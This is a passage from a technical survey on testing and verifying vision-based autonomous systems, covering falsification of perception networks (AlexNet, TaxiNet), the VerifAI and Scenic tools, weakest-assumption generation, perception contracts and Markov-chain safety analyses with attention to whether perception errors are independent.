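5. If the two disagree on more than a chosen share of these points, add more points to the first set and repeat.

Suppose the network detects a car at lateral position 0.2 and misses it at 0.6, with distance and brightness unchanged. If a detection counts as 1 and a miss as 0, linear interpolation gives 0.5 at position 0.4. With a cut-off at 0.5, f̃ predicts misses beyond 0.4. If the network detects the car up to position 0.5, then f̃ is wrong between 0.4 and 0.5, and a test point in that interval reveals the mistake. There is no proof that the loop ever ends, although it always did in the experiments.

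Dreossi and colleagues applied this to AlexNet and Inception-v3, using 1,000 lattice points for each. On 300 random test scenes, f̃ disagreed with AlexNet 26 times (an error rate of 0.0867) and with Inception-v3 52 times (0.1733). These rates measure how well f̃ approximates each network, not how accurate the network is. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more pictures than AlexNet did. Its errors may be harder to interpolate because they are more scattered, and at least one was an isolated miss in a cluster of correct answers.

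Both approximations are also coarse at the relevant distances, between 30 and 60 m. A thousand points in a cube are roughly a tenth of an axis apart, which is 20 m on the distance axis, and only about 150 of them lie in that range. The region of uncertainty is supposed to narrow the analyser's search, but this experiment sampled the whole of A. Placing all 1,000 points between 30 and 60 m would have made them almost seven times as dense there.

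### From a missed car to a collision

The last step maps pictures back to the system's inputs. When the car starts at 25 mph with a gap of 40 m, the distance value is fixed at 0.2, while lateral position and brightness can vary. At brightness 0.2, f̃ predicts that AlexNet misses cars at lateral positions between 0.4 and 0.5, near the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues therefore ran the complete braking model from this start with the picture γ(0.5, 0.2, 0.2). The car crashed, with a robustness value of −24.60.

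The table lists this run and the others they report for AlexNet.

| Speed and gap | Scene | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | car in the middle of the road | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | car in the middle of the road | −23.86 | collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | car moved to the right | 9.09 | safe |
| 31 mph, 56 m | car in the middle of the road | −24.38 | collision |
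| 31 mph, 56 m | car moved to the left | 12.41 | safe |
| 28 mph, 50 m | suspected miss | 9.93 | safe |
| 24 mph, 35 m | suspected miss | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 mph, 45 m | suspected miss | 7.67 | safe |

The runs with the car moved sideways are the best evidence that the network's errors cause the collisions. The speed (27 mph), gap (45 m) and brightness stay the same, and the only change is that the obstacle stands where AlexNet recognises it.

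Dreossi and colleagues call the misclassifications in the last three rows "benign" because the car stops in time. But these runs start in the region of uncertainty, where a network that misses the other car in every picture causes a crash, so AlexNet must have detected the other car at some point. Either it missed that car only briefly, or f̃ had predicted an error that never happened. The robustness values are close to those of the runs with the other car moved sideways, which suggests that the detection came early.

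Whatever the explanation, three of the six suspected failures in the table turned out to be harmless, so the final run is necessary. The isolated Inception-v3 error was the one at 4.88 m, too close for the camera to matter. Because the runs were few and all hand-picked, the experiment shows that AlexNet's errors can cause a crash, but not how often they would.

### A cow detector tested without the abstractions

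For their other case study, Dreossi and colleagues used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The car follows a fixed route and brakes when a small neural network detects a cow in the camera image. They trained the network on 800 road images and validated it on another 200, of which it classified 95% correctly and got about ten wrong.

The feature space again had three axes: the cow's position (up to 4 m to either side), its rotation, and the strength of the red colour channel. Halton and grid sampling both revealed a cluster of misclassified scenes in one corner of the space. A validation accuracy of 0.95 does not reveal such a cluster. In most simulator runs with misclassified images, the car hit the cow.

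This study skipped the optimistic and pessimistic abstractions and searched the real system directly. That saves two analyses, but without a run under perfect perception from the same start, an engineer can't tell whether a car that hit the cow would have stopped if the network had detected it.

### VerifAI and Scenic

Researchers at Berkeley developed the approach further in VerifAI, an open-source toolkit. It runs the whole closed loop for every scene instead of testing the network on pictures first and the vehicle afterwards. As Torfah and colleagues describe it, a sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, and a simulator turns the point into sensor data and runs the system. A monitor then computes the robustness value, which is stored in a table. Active samplers use the table to choose scenes where the system is more likely to fail, while passive samplers such as Halton don't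 use it.

Each point now requires running a full simulation instead of classifying one picture. But the simulator renders new pictures as the vehicle moves, so nobody has to guess how a single misclassified picture affects the rest of the drive.

Engineers describe the feature space in a language called Scenic. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over whole scenes, so it can rule out nonsensical combinations that a list of ranges would allow, such as heavy rain from a clear sky. In the TaxiNet program, it rains in a third of the runs, and only under the three cloud types that can bring rain. Scenic can also express geometric constraints between objects and how objects behave over time, and it works with different simulators.

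At first, a Scenic program could only define a fixed distribution, so a search algorithm could not use earlier test results to choose the next test. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) added parameters whose values an external sampler chooses. For example, an engineer can now draw the colours of two cars at random and let an optimiser choose the distance between them.

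### Tracing TaxiNet's failures to their causes

The same study used both tools to test, diagnose and retrain TaxiNet. The network in this version estimates the aircraft's heading as well as its offset from the centreline. Boeing's requirement was an offset of at most 1.5 m. Since the aircraft could start up to 8 m away, Fremont and colleagues gave it ten seconds to get there:

F_[0,10] G(|offset| ≤ 1.5)

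The aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline during the first ten seconds and then stay within that distance until the 30-second run ends.

The Boeing team at first did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so that the Berkeley team would not know where to expect gaps. After the first round of experiments, Boeing disclosed the training parameters, and the Berkeley team trained its own copy and repeated the experiments on it. The published numbers come from this copy.

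Finding failures was easy. In more than 4,000 random runs over the six-dimensional feature space, the aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2%, and in 9.1% it left the runway. The robustness values, plotted against one feature at a time, then revealed three patterns:

- The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning, when the light is dim.
- It veered off the runway if it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, where the markings disappear.
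- In the early afternoon it did worse under a clear sky than under dark clouds, although the picture was brighter.

The afternoon pattern was puzzling because the network did very well at noon, when the light is brightest. The researchers compared the pictures and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. The network's performance fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator and repeated the runs, the fluctuations disappeared.

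To find which part of the system caused the failures, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. This is in effect the optimistic abstraction M⁺, applied after the search instead of before it. Every run met the requirement, so the steering controller had not caused any of the failures. Running M⁺ only on known failures also takes less computation than finding its whole validity domain, and it fills the gap left by the cow study.

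### Retraining on what the search found

The table compares the original network with three retrained versions. All four had training sets of the same size.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program used for testing | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton points from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Scenes concentrated on problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

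Retraining on random scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the runway intersection remained a problem, even with Halton points. For the last version, Fremont and colleagues raised the share of training images from around the intersection (1,200 to 1,600 m) from 20% to 50% and the share from the first 400 m from 20% to 35%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the other two retrained versions, presumably because fewer of its training images came from that part.

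Training on random scenes produced 27 of the 31 percentage points gained, and anyone could have generated those scenes without a diagnosis, before running any tests. It also helped that the training images came from the same Scenic program as the test runs, so the network was tested on the kind of scenes it had just learned from. Using the diagnosis added about three points over the Halton version. With about 4,000 runs per network, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance.

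VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler can also find the problem areas automatically. It starts from the original distribution and repeatedly shifts probability towards the scenes that failed. After around 1,200 runs with the network retrained on random scenes, it put 79% of the probability on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% on those between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% on the first 200 m. The plots had shown the worst performance in these same areas.

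Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random scenes and trained it further on its old images plus 20% new ones. With more random scenes, the share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85%. With scenes from the distribution learned by the cross-entropy sampler, it stayed at 82%, and with images of the intersection alone, it fell to 73%. A search that finds failures efficiently therefore does not necessarily produce good training data. Fremont and colleagues went through only one cycle of testing and retraining, and they consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only ever a prototype.

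*Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) uses closed-loop simulation to guide the retraining of networks for a drone that lands by camera. The method trains several networks on images with different scale and brightness settings, runs ten simulated landings with each, and passes the numbers of successes to an optimiser that proposes the next settings. The initial networks ranged from zero to ten successful landings. Ten attempts give a noisy estimate, however. If a network lands 7 times out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 35% to 93%.

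### Starting from the crash instead of the network

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises standard perception scores for treating all errors equally. Several recent methods therefore evaluate errors by their effect on the whole system.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) report the strongest experiment of this kind in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested a commercial driving system for trucks in a simulated highway scenario in which another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. At every time step, they added an error to the other vehicle's perceived position instead of rendering images. The errors are normally distributed, and their spread grows with distance. For a vehicle 50 m ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m. Torc Robotics, which develops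 self-driving trucks, funded the work and employs three of the paper's authors.

Ordinary random sampling found nothing. In 2,000 runs, the truck never collided, whereas a simple textbook driver model had collided in 40.1% of its runs. Two search methods did find collisions:

- Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the errors. The agent receives a higher reward for more probable errors and a penalty if the run ends without a collision, which is larger the farther the truck stayed from the other vehicle.
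- Diffusion-based failure sampling starts with 500 random error sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them, and repeats this with sequences from the model.

After 1,000 training runs each, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs, and diffusion-based sampling did so in 3.1%. These percentages measure how well each search finds collisions and are not estimates of the crash rate. The 2,000 runs without a crash give an upper bound of about 0.15% on the crash rate under the assumed errors, at 95% confidence.

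Diffusion-based sampling may be the more useful method, despite its lower percentage. Its collisions were more varied and came from errors about as probable as ordinary random ones, while the stress-testing collisions needed far less probable errors and followed much the same pattern. In five of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, the truck's brakes could still have prevented the crash. The other four would have required a deceleration above 7 m/s², more than the truck can achieve. Better perception might have prevented these too, since the truck never crashed under ordinary errors.

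To explain the failures, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a set of data, to 300 collisions from stress testing. They grouped the patterns into three types and reconstructed a typical error sequence for each. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Errors along the road mattered more than errors to the side.

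The experiment works in the opposite direction to the desert-road study. Dreossi and colleagues start with errors the network actually makes and check whether they cause a crash. Warner and colleagues start with crashes and leave open whether any real perception system would make the errors behind them. Warner and colleagues propose treating the error distribution as an upper bound, so that a truck whose sensors stay within it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This doesn't follow if real errors persist from one step to the next, as a network's errors tend to when successive images look alike. Their model draws a new, independent error at every step, so the chance that 30 errors in a row all exceed one standard deviation in the same direction is about 10⁻²⁴.

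A search for failures does not bound the failure rate. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) obtains a bound by combining random tests with proofs in a tool that builds on Scenic. In its braking example, a car takes the median of distance readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. The tool only has to simulate the remaining conditions, which play much the same role as the region of uncertainty.

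If the proof covers 60% of the scenes, an engineer can draw about 750 random scenes and simulate only the 300 or so that it doesn't cover. If none of them fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.4%, compared with 1% for 300 runs without the proof. However, the camera's reading in this example is the true distance plus a little random noise, so the case study contains no real perception errors.

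Other searches target systems with no separate perception component. *FATE-VLA* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. On four such models, a search that learns to predict failures raised the failure rate of the tests by up to 29.7% over random testing. Because these models have no position estimate to replace with the true value, an engineer can't run the check that cleared TaxiNet's steering controller.

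### Errors outside the chosen features

Every search that uses a semantic feature space depends on someone's choice of features, and taking more samples from the same space won't reveal errors caused by features that were left out. The desert-road study varied three properties of a single car on a single road, so it could not have found that AlexNet misses, say, motorcycles or cars at a junction. TaxiNet's six features include no other aircraft, no snow and no damaged markings.

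The TaxiNet study suggests that a missing factor is sometimes a less severe problem than it sounds, because it can become visible through a feature that controls it. Neither the intersection nor the aircraft's shadow was among the six features, but both showed up in the results. The position along the runway determines when the intersection is in view, and the time of day and the clouds determine the shadow. The researchers also tested a tyre mark on the runway as another candidate feature, and removed it when it made almost no difference.

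But the same study also best illustrates the objection. With shadows turned off, the afternoon failures disappeared from the simulation. If the simulator could not draw shadows, the search would have shown TaxiNet working well on clear afternoons, and the feature list would have looked just as complete.

One response is to let software find the features instead of guessing them in advance. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) does this with an image generator, which turns a long list of internal numbers into a picture. The paper's tool, Detect, changes these numbers in a controlled way, records which changes alter the tested network's output, and uses a vision-language model to name what changed in the picture. It found networks that rely on shortcuts, as well as bugs that accuracy scores don't capture. But Detect tests the network alone,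 so an engineer would still have to add each feature to a closed-loop simulation to learn whether it matters for safety. Detect also can't vary features that the generator hasn't learned to draw.

Another response is to replace the hand-built scene with a camera model learned from data. The world model in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* is meant to capture the variation the sensor produces. It reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, even though the GANs had up to 130 times as many parameters. The paper's verification procedure decided every part of an emergency braking benchmark, where the best previous tool had left 38% undecided. But that benchmark used a GAN as its camera model, so the result doesn't show whether the new world model helps find failures that a simpler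 one would miss.

Simulation cannot confirm that a feature list is complete. In a deterministic simulator, two runs with the same six values always end the same way, even if the list omits something important. Real runs can reveal an omission. If an aircraft taxis twice at the same hour, in the same weather and from the same position, but follows the centreline only once, something outside the list made the difference.

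## Which perception errors the rest of the system can tolerate

A search for dangerous errors can also start from the network's outputs. The engineer asks which sequences of labels or position estimates the controller can receive without the system violating its specification. The answer depends only on the controller, the vehicle and the requirement, so the analysis needs no images and retraining the network does not change the result. The analysis does not show whether a particular network produces only the permitted sequences, which is harder to establish.

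For a start in the region of uncertainty, the resulting condition on the outputs states which sequences of answers are safe.

### The weakest assumption

An assumption about a network is a condition on its outputs that guarantees the system's safety. "The network is always right" is usually such a condition, but no real network meets it. The weakest assumption is the least demanding one. For a system M without its network and a requirement P, it is the condition A_w for which the following holds for every possible network N:

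M combined with N satisfies P exactly when N satisfies A_w.

In 2002, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published an algorithm that computes weakest assumptions for ordinary software components. It works on labelled transition systems, which are diagrams of states connected by named actions.

A braking example shows the steps. A car approaches an obstacle through three positions: far, middle and near. At each position the network outputs "vehicle" or "clear". After "vehicle" the car brakes to a stop, and after "clear" it moves on to the next position. The road is either dry or wet, and the network's output doesn't indicate which. From the near position, the car can still stop on a dry road, but on a wet road it slides into the obstacle whatever the network outputs.

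1. Compose the system with the property. The property "no collision" adds an error state, and every collision leads to it. At "dry, near" the answer "clear" leads to the error state, and at "wet, near" the slide does.
2. Hide every action outside the network's interface. The state of the road and the slide become unobservable steps.
3. Propagate the error backwards. No answer can prevent the slide, so "wet, near" itself becomes an error state. The answer "clear" at "wet, middle" therefore leads straight to an error. "Dry, near" stays as it is, because the answer "vehicle" still saves the car.
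4. Determinise, which means merging the states that the same answers can lead to. Before the first answer the car is at "dry, far" or "wet, far". After one "clear" it is at "dry, middle" or "wet, middle". After two it is at "dry, near" or in the error state. A merged state that contains an error counts as an error.
5. Allow any answer after the car has stopped, then delete the error state and every transition into it.

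What remains is the weakest assumption: the network must answer "vehicle" at least once in the first two pictures.

If the interface also included the state of the road, the assumption would allow two misses on a dry road and one on a wet road. Leaving information out of the interface can only make the assumption stricter. If too much is missing, the assumption may rule out every sequence of outputs, even though a good network would be safe.

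### What TaxiNet may get wrong

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the method to TaxiNet. They required the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. The simplest version of their model has three positions (left, centre, right), each about 5.3 m wide, and three headings (left, straight, right), so the network can report nine combinations. The controller responds to each report with a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. They first confirmed that the model is safe with perfect perception, so any later violation must come from wrong estimates.

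They also changed the 2002 algorithm to propagate errors backwards across updates of the aircraft's true state as well as across unobservable steps. This change is needed because the network reads the true state and cannot block the reading.

A second algorithm extracts local specifications from the resulting error diagram. Each one covers one true state and lists the estimates that do not lead to a violation. For example, when the aircraft is on the right and heading right, only a left turn keeps it safe. Three estimates produce a left turn: "centre, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "right, heading right". The first two are wrong, but the aircraft is just as safe with them as with the correct estimate.

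The table lists the seven states the aircraft can reach. The last two columns combine the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured on 11,108 images from Boeing. The calculation, like their model, treats position and heading errors as independent of each other.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Reports allowed (of 9) | Report exactly right | Report allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
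| Centre, straight | all | 9 | 65% | 100% |
| Centre, heading left | straight, right | 6 | 92% | 99.8% |
| Centre, heading right | straight, left | 6 | 50% | 90% |
| Left, straight | straight, right | 6 | 22% | 99% |
| Left, heading left | right | 3 | 31% | 97% |
| Right, straight | straight, left | 6 | 41% | 88% |
| Right, heading right | left | 3 | 31% | 74% |

The network's accuracy is a poor guide to danger here. When the aircraft is on the left and pointing straight ahead, the network is least accurate. 78% of its reports are wrong, yet only about 1% of them cause a violation. In the last row it is right more often, but a quarter of its reports cause a violation. Retraining the network on its least accurate state would therefore not address the more dangerous reports, which occur on the other side of the taxiway.

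Boeing uses the local specifications to help write requirements for the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest, but have not tried, using the specifications as a more lenient training target, since the network would only have to choose a safe report rather than an exact one.

Local specifications refer to the true state, which the aircraft doesn't know while it taxis. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, so a runtime monitor can check it. They repeated the computation for finer divisions of the taxiway.

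| Positions across the taxiway | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 261 | 13 | 0.13 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The assumptions are small. With n positions, their size is always 3n − 2, the number of combinations of position and heading the aircraft can reach, since it is never at the left edge heading right or at the right edge heading left. In the model, the aircraft starts at a known point and each command moves it in exactly one way. The sequence of estimates determines the commands, which determine where the aircraft is. The assumption can therefore track the true position by dead reckoning, even if the estimates are wrong.

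On a real taxiway, wind, slipping tyres or an imprecise start would soon make this tracking wrong. An engineer could model such disturbances by giving each command several possible outcomes. Determinising would then merge more and more states, and one dangerous state among them is enough to forbid a report, so the assumption would become stricter and could end up forbidding every report. The small sizes therefore show that the algorithm can handle hundreds of possible outputs, but they show much less about how it would perform with realistic aircraft dynamics.

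### Permitted errors around a continuous state

Dividing a taxiway into cells suits a network whose output is a label. For a network that estimates a distance, it is more natural to ask how far the estimate may be from the truth. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* computes a permitted set of estimates around each true value z*:

R(z*) = {z : ‖z − (A z* + b)‖ ≤ r}

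The tolerated estimates form a ball of radius r around the point A z* + b. The method divides the vehicle's states into cells and finds A, b and r for each one. A and b come from linear regression on the network's actual outputs, so they describe its typical bias in that part of the state space. The method chooses r only to ensure safety. An optimiser looks for the estimate closest to the centre that would make the next state break the requirement for some state in the cell, and the method sets r just below that distance. Any perception system whose estimates always stay inside these balls is therefore safe, and a program verifier confirmed this for the controller's code.

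As a one-dimensional example, suppose a vehicle is d metres to the right of the lane centre, and at each step its controller corrects half the estimated offset z. The new offset is d − z/2. If the offset must never grow, z must lie between 0 and 4d. For an unbiased network the ball is centred on d, and the nearest unsafe estimates are just below 0, so r is d. The network may therefore be wrong by up to 1 m at an offset of 1 m, by up to 10 cm at 10 cm, and not at all at the lane centre.

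The same thing happened in the main case study, a simulated electric vehicle that keeps its lane using LaneNet, a public lane-detection network. The simulation covered offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15 degrees, on three types of road in two kinds of light, with at least 300 training images per cell. The study measured each cell's conformance, the share of the network's outputs on separate test images that fell inside the permitted ball. In the finest of three partitions, with 160 cells, conformance exceeded 90% in several cells but was very low in a band through the centre, where the vehicle is nearly where it should be.

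That band arises because the study's proof required that a measure of tracking error not grow in any single step. The vehicle only has to stay within 2 m of the lane centre. In the one-dimensional example, this weaker requirement permits perception errors of up to 4 m at the centre, because even a badly wrong correction leaves the vehicle within bounds. Low conformance near the centre therefore doesn't indicate that the network is dangerous. Tests with two other measures of tracking error moved the band, which supports this explanation. A second case study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of maize or tobacco, showed the same pattern.

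Conformance rose when the test images came only from two-lane roads. This suggests that one could find a validity domain over environments by narrowing the range of roads, light or weather until the network's outputs fit inside the permitted balls. The study proposes using the results to help define operational design domains.

A conformance of 90% is far from a guarantee. If each estimate independently has a 10% chance of falling outside the ball, only 12% of 20-step runs stay inside throughout. But many runs that leave the ball are safe. In the example, estimates between 2d and 4d lie outside the ball but do no harm. The radius also has to suit the worst state in the cell, so it can be stricter than other states need. The study warns against reading conformance as a probability of safety, partly because its test images are spread uniformly over each cell, while the states encountered in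 real driving are not.

Mitra, one of its co-authors, and others later developed perception contracts, with applications including automatic landing. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, group these contracts with the weakest assumptions for TaxiNet. Both specify conditions under which the system is safe if the network always meets them, but neither can quantify how safe the system is if the network sometimes doesn't. This limitation matters for TaxiNet because it fails to meet its conditions on a quarter of the images in one state.

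### Perception that errs at random

An engineer can treat the network's errors as random. Developers routinely use a table called a confusion matrix to count how often a network gives each answer for each true state. Dividing each true state's row by its total gives the probability of each answer in that state. The controller turns each answer into a command that moves the vehicle, so the whole loop becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one.

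A three-state chain is enough to show the calculation. An aircraft is at the centre of the taxiway, at its edge, or off it. The network classifies each image as "centre" or "edge" and is wrong for 10% of the images taken at each of those two positions. At the centre, an error makes the aircraft turn and takes it to the edge. At the edge, a correct classification brings the aircraft back to the centre, and an error lets it roll off the taxiway.

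| From | To centre | To edge | To off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let cₙ and eₙ be the probabilities of leaving the taxiway within n steps from the centre and from the edge. Both are zero for n = 0, and then

cₙ = 0.9 cₙ₋₁ + 0.1 eₙ₋₁

eₙ = 0.9 cₙ₋₁ + 0.1

An aircraft that starts at the centre can't leave in one step and has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of leaving within two. For 20 steps, the recursion gives a 16% chance of leaving if it starts at the centre and 24% if it starts at the edge.

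The validity domain now needs a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the domain includes the start at the centre but not the start at the edge. If the start is random, the domain includes every distribution that puts up to about half its probability on the edge. The domain also depends on the environment. If the network is wrong in only 5% of daylight images, the two probabilities fall to 4% and 9%, so both starts are in the domain in daylight.

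*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* did this for TaxiNet in 2023, using five positions, three headings and the same 11,108 images. The aircraft points straight ahead in 7,035 of them. The network classified 67.5% of these correctly and 30.4% as heading left. It was correct for 96% of the images with a left heading but only 52% of those with a right heading. It classified 11% of the right-heading images as heading left, an error that can make the controller turn the aircraft even farther right.

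The chain doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the analysis is fast. PRISM, a standard tool for such models, took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. Accounting for the limited number of images was much slower. The tool that computes confidence intervals for the whole system couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours.

The choice of grid probably matters more than sampling error. The 11% above comes from 1,972 images and has a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, has a 7.7% probability of violating one of the two limits within two steps in the model with three positions, and a 1.0% probability in the model with five, although both models use the same network and images. In each model, a turn moves the aircraft sideways by one cell, which is 5.3 m in the first and 3.2 m in the second, and neither width is based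 on how fast the aircraft really moves. The probabilities are therefore useful for comparing conditions on the same grid, but unreliable as forecasts.

### One error model per lighting condition

A single confusion matrix averages over every condition in the data. Watson and colleagues split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and found that the network gets the heading right in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. In the dark images where the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network outputs "centreline, heading left" more often than the correct answer (621 images against 499).

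They therefore build a separate Markov chain for each environment condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. They summarise each scenario by a matrix A, which gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state, and a vector b, which gives the probability of a violation from each starting state. If x is the distribution of starting states, the probability of a violation is x·b, and the domain for a limit ε is the set of all x with

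x·b ≤ ε

The summary of two scenarios in a row is (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂). The term A₁b₂ covers runs that survive the first scenario and fail in the second.

The table gives the worst-case probability of a violation in two scenarios of 20 steps each. In every column, at least 90% of the starts are as described, and the calculation places the rest wherever they make a violation most likely.

| Light | On the centreline, straight | Within 4.8 m of the centreline | More than 4.8 m to the right |
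|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

With a limit of 10%, the domain contains the first two kinds of start in bright light and excludes every case that includes darkness. An engineer who used only the single matrix in the last row would have rejected the system in all conditions, although it works tolerably well in daylight.

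An operator often can't predict the order in which conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues prove a bound for this case. Suppose that, from every start distribution in some set, each scenario causes a violation with probability at most ε, and that the runs without a violation end in a distribution that is also in the set. Then k scenarios in any order cause a violation with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet in bright light, they found such a set with ε = 0.01, so the bound after 100 steps (five scenarios) is 4.9%. For any mixture of bright and dark, they use ε = 0.306, and the bound over the same 100 steps is 84%, which is of little practical use.

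The rule needs a correct ε, and the one in the paper's example is wrong. The example has two safe states, with violation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and neither state may have more than 70% of the starts. The paper gives ε as 0.15, but with 70% of the starts in the first state, the violation probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. This error does not affect the rule itself.

In a second case study, a simulated model racing car navigates with a laser scanner, and each scenario is a segment of track. When the car starts well aligned, it fails with probability 33.8% on four left turns and 6.9% on four right turns. On straight track of any length, it provably never fails in the model. An engineer could conclude that the car should race only clockwise for now. The analysis assumes that the controller always knows which kind of segment the car is on.

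### When errors persist

All these chains rely on the assumption that, given the true state and the condition, each step's error is drawn from the confusion matrix independently of earlier errors. But real errors tend to persist, because successive pictures look alike.

The following table shows how much this can matter for the three-state aircraft. In each row, the network is wrong on 10% of all pictures and the aircraft starts at the centre.

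| How the errors occur | Off within 2 steps | Off within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 1% | 16% |
| In bursts that last two steps on average | 5% | 42% |
| At every step of one run in ten, never in the others | 10% | 10% |

Assuming that perception errors are independent makes short runs look much safer than they are. Over 20 steps, the assumption can underestimate or overestimate the risk. Short bursts of errors are the worst case in the table, because two errors in a row are enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway and a new burst can begin at any time. Errors that last for a whole run cause failures only in the few runs that have them.

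The TaxiNet results allow a partial test. Watson and colleagues' single matrix amounts to choosing bright or dark lighting at random at every step, in proportion to how often each occurs in the images. Real lighting conditions last much longer than one step. Heading accuracy is 91.25% in bright images, 53.87% in dark ones and 69.99% overall, so about 57% of the images must be dark. If 57% of runs are dark throughout and the rest are bright throughout, the three columns of the lighting table average roughly 33%, 44% and 44%. Choosing the lighting again at each step gives 31%, 46% and 40%.

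So for light, assuming that errors are independent hardly changes the average over 40 steps, but it hides that nearly all the violations happen in the dark. Light is also the only cause of persistent errors tested here. Within each lighting condition, Watson and colleagues still draw errors independently, although other causes can last for many steps too. The runway marking that Chakraborty and Bansal found misled the network for as long as the marking was in view, and the aircraft's shadow affected the network for whole afternoons.

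A safeguard in the 2023 analysis depends much more heavily on independence. The system checks certain neuron values for signs of a likely error and takes a new picture if the check fails. After ten failures in a row, the aircraft has to stop. About 82.1% of images pass, and the network is somewhat more accurate on those (76% instead of 70% for heading). The model assumes that each new picture passes with the same probability, so ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But if the first picture fails because it is dark, a second taken a moment later from the same place will most likely fail too, and the aircraft would have to stop far more often than the model predicts.

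An engineer would need recorded sequences of pictures, rather than separate ones, to test directly whether errors are independent. If the network errs in 10% of pictures, independent errors would occur in two successive pictures 1% of the time. A recording would show whether the real rate is about 1% or higher, such as 8%. If the errors are not independent, the engineer can still repair the chain by adding the previous error, or its cause, to the state, but this multiplies the number of states and requires error rates for each combination.

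*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* at least states that it assumes a fixed distribution of inputs and independently drawn test images. More papers should state their assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems and found that papers often leave assumptions about perception vague and rarely state those about neural components at all.

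### Contracts that cover whole runs

Testing complete simulated runs avoids the independence assumption, because errors persist in the simulation for as long as their simulated causes do. ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues that combines proofs with random tests, works this way. The engineer divides the system into components and gives each one a contract, which consists of an assumption about the component's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Both are formulas over time, so a contract can cover a whole run. For the emergency brake with three sensors, the contracts are:

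- The perception system reports the distance to the car ahead to within a given error.
- If the reported distance is below a danger threshold that depends on speed, the controller brakes fully.
- Under full braking, the car loses at least a given amount of speed.

The engineer then gives a machine-checkable proof that the three contracts together keep the car at the required distance. Each contract may need a different kind of evidence. The engineer can prove the contract for the controller, since the controller's code doesn't depend on the weather, and can use separate measurements to support the one for the brakes. The perception contract needs random tests, at least in conditions where the sensor manufacturers give no guarantee.

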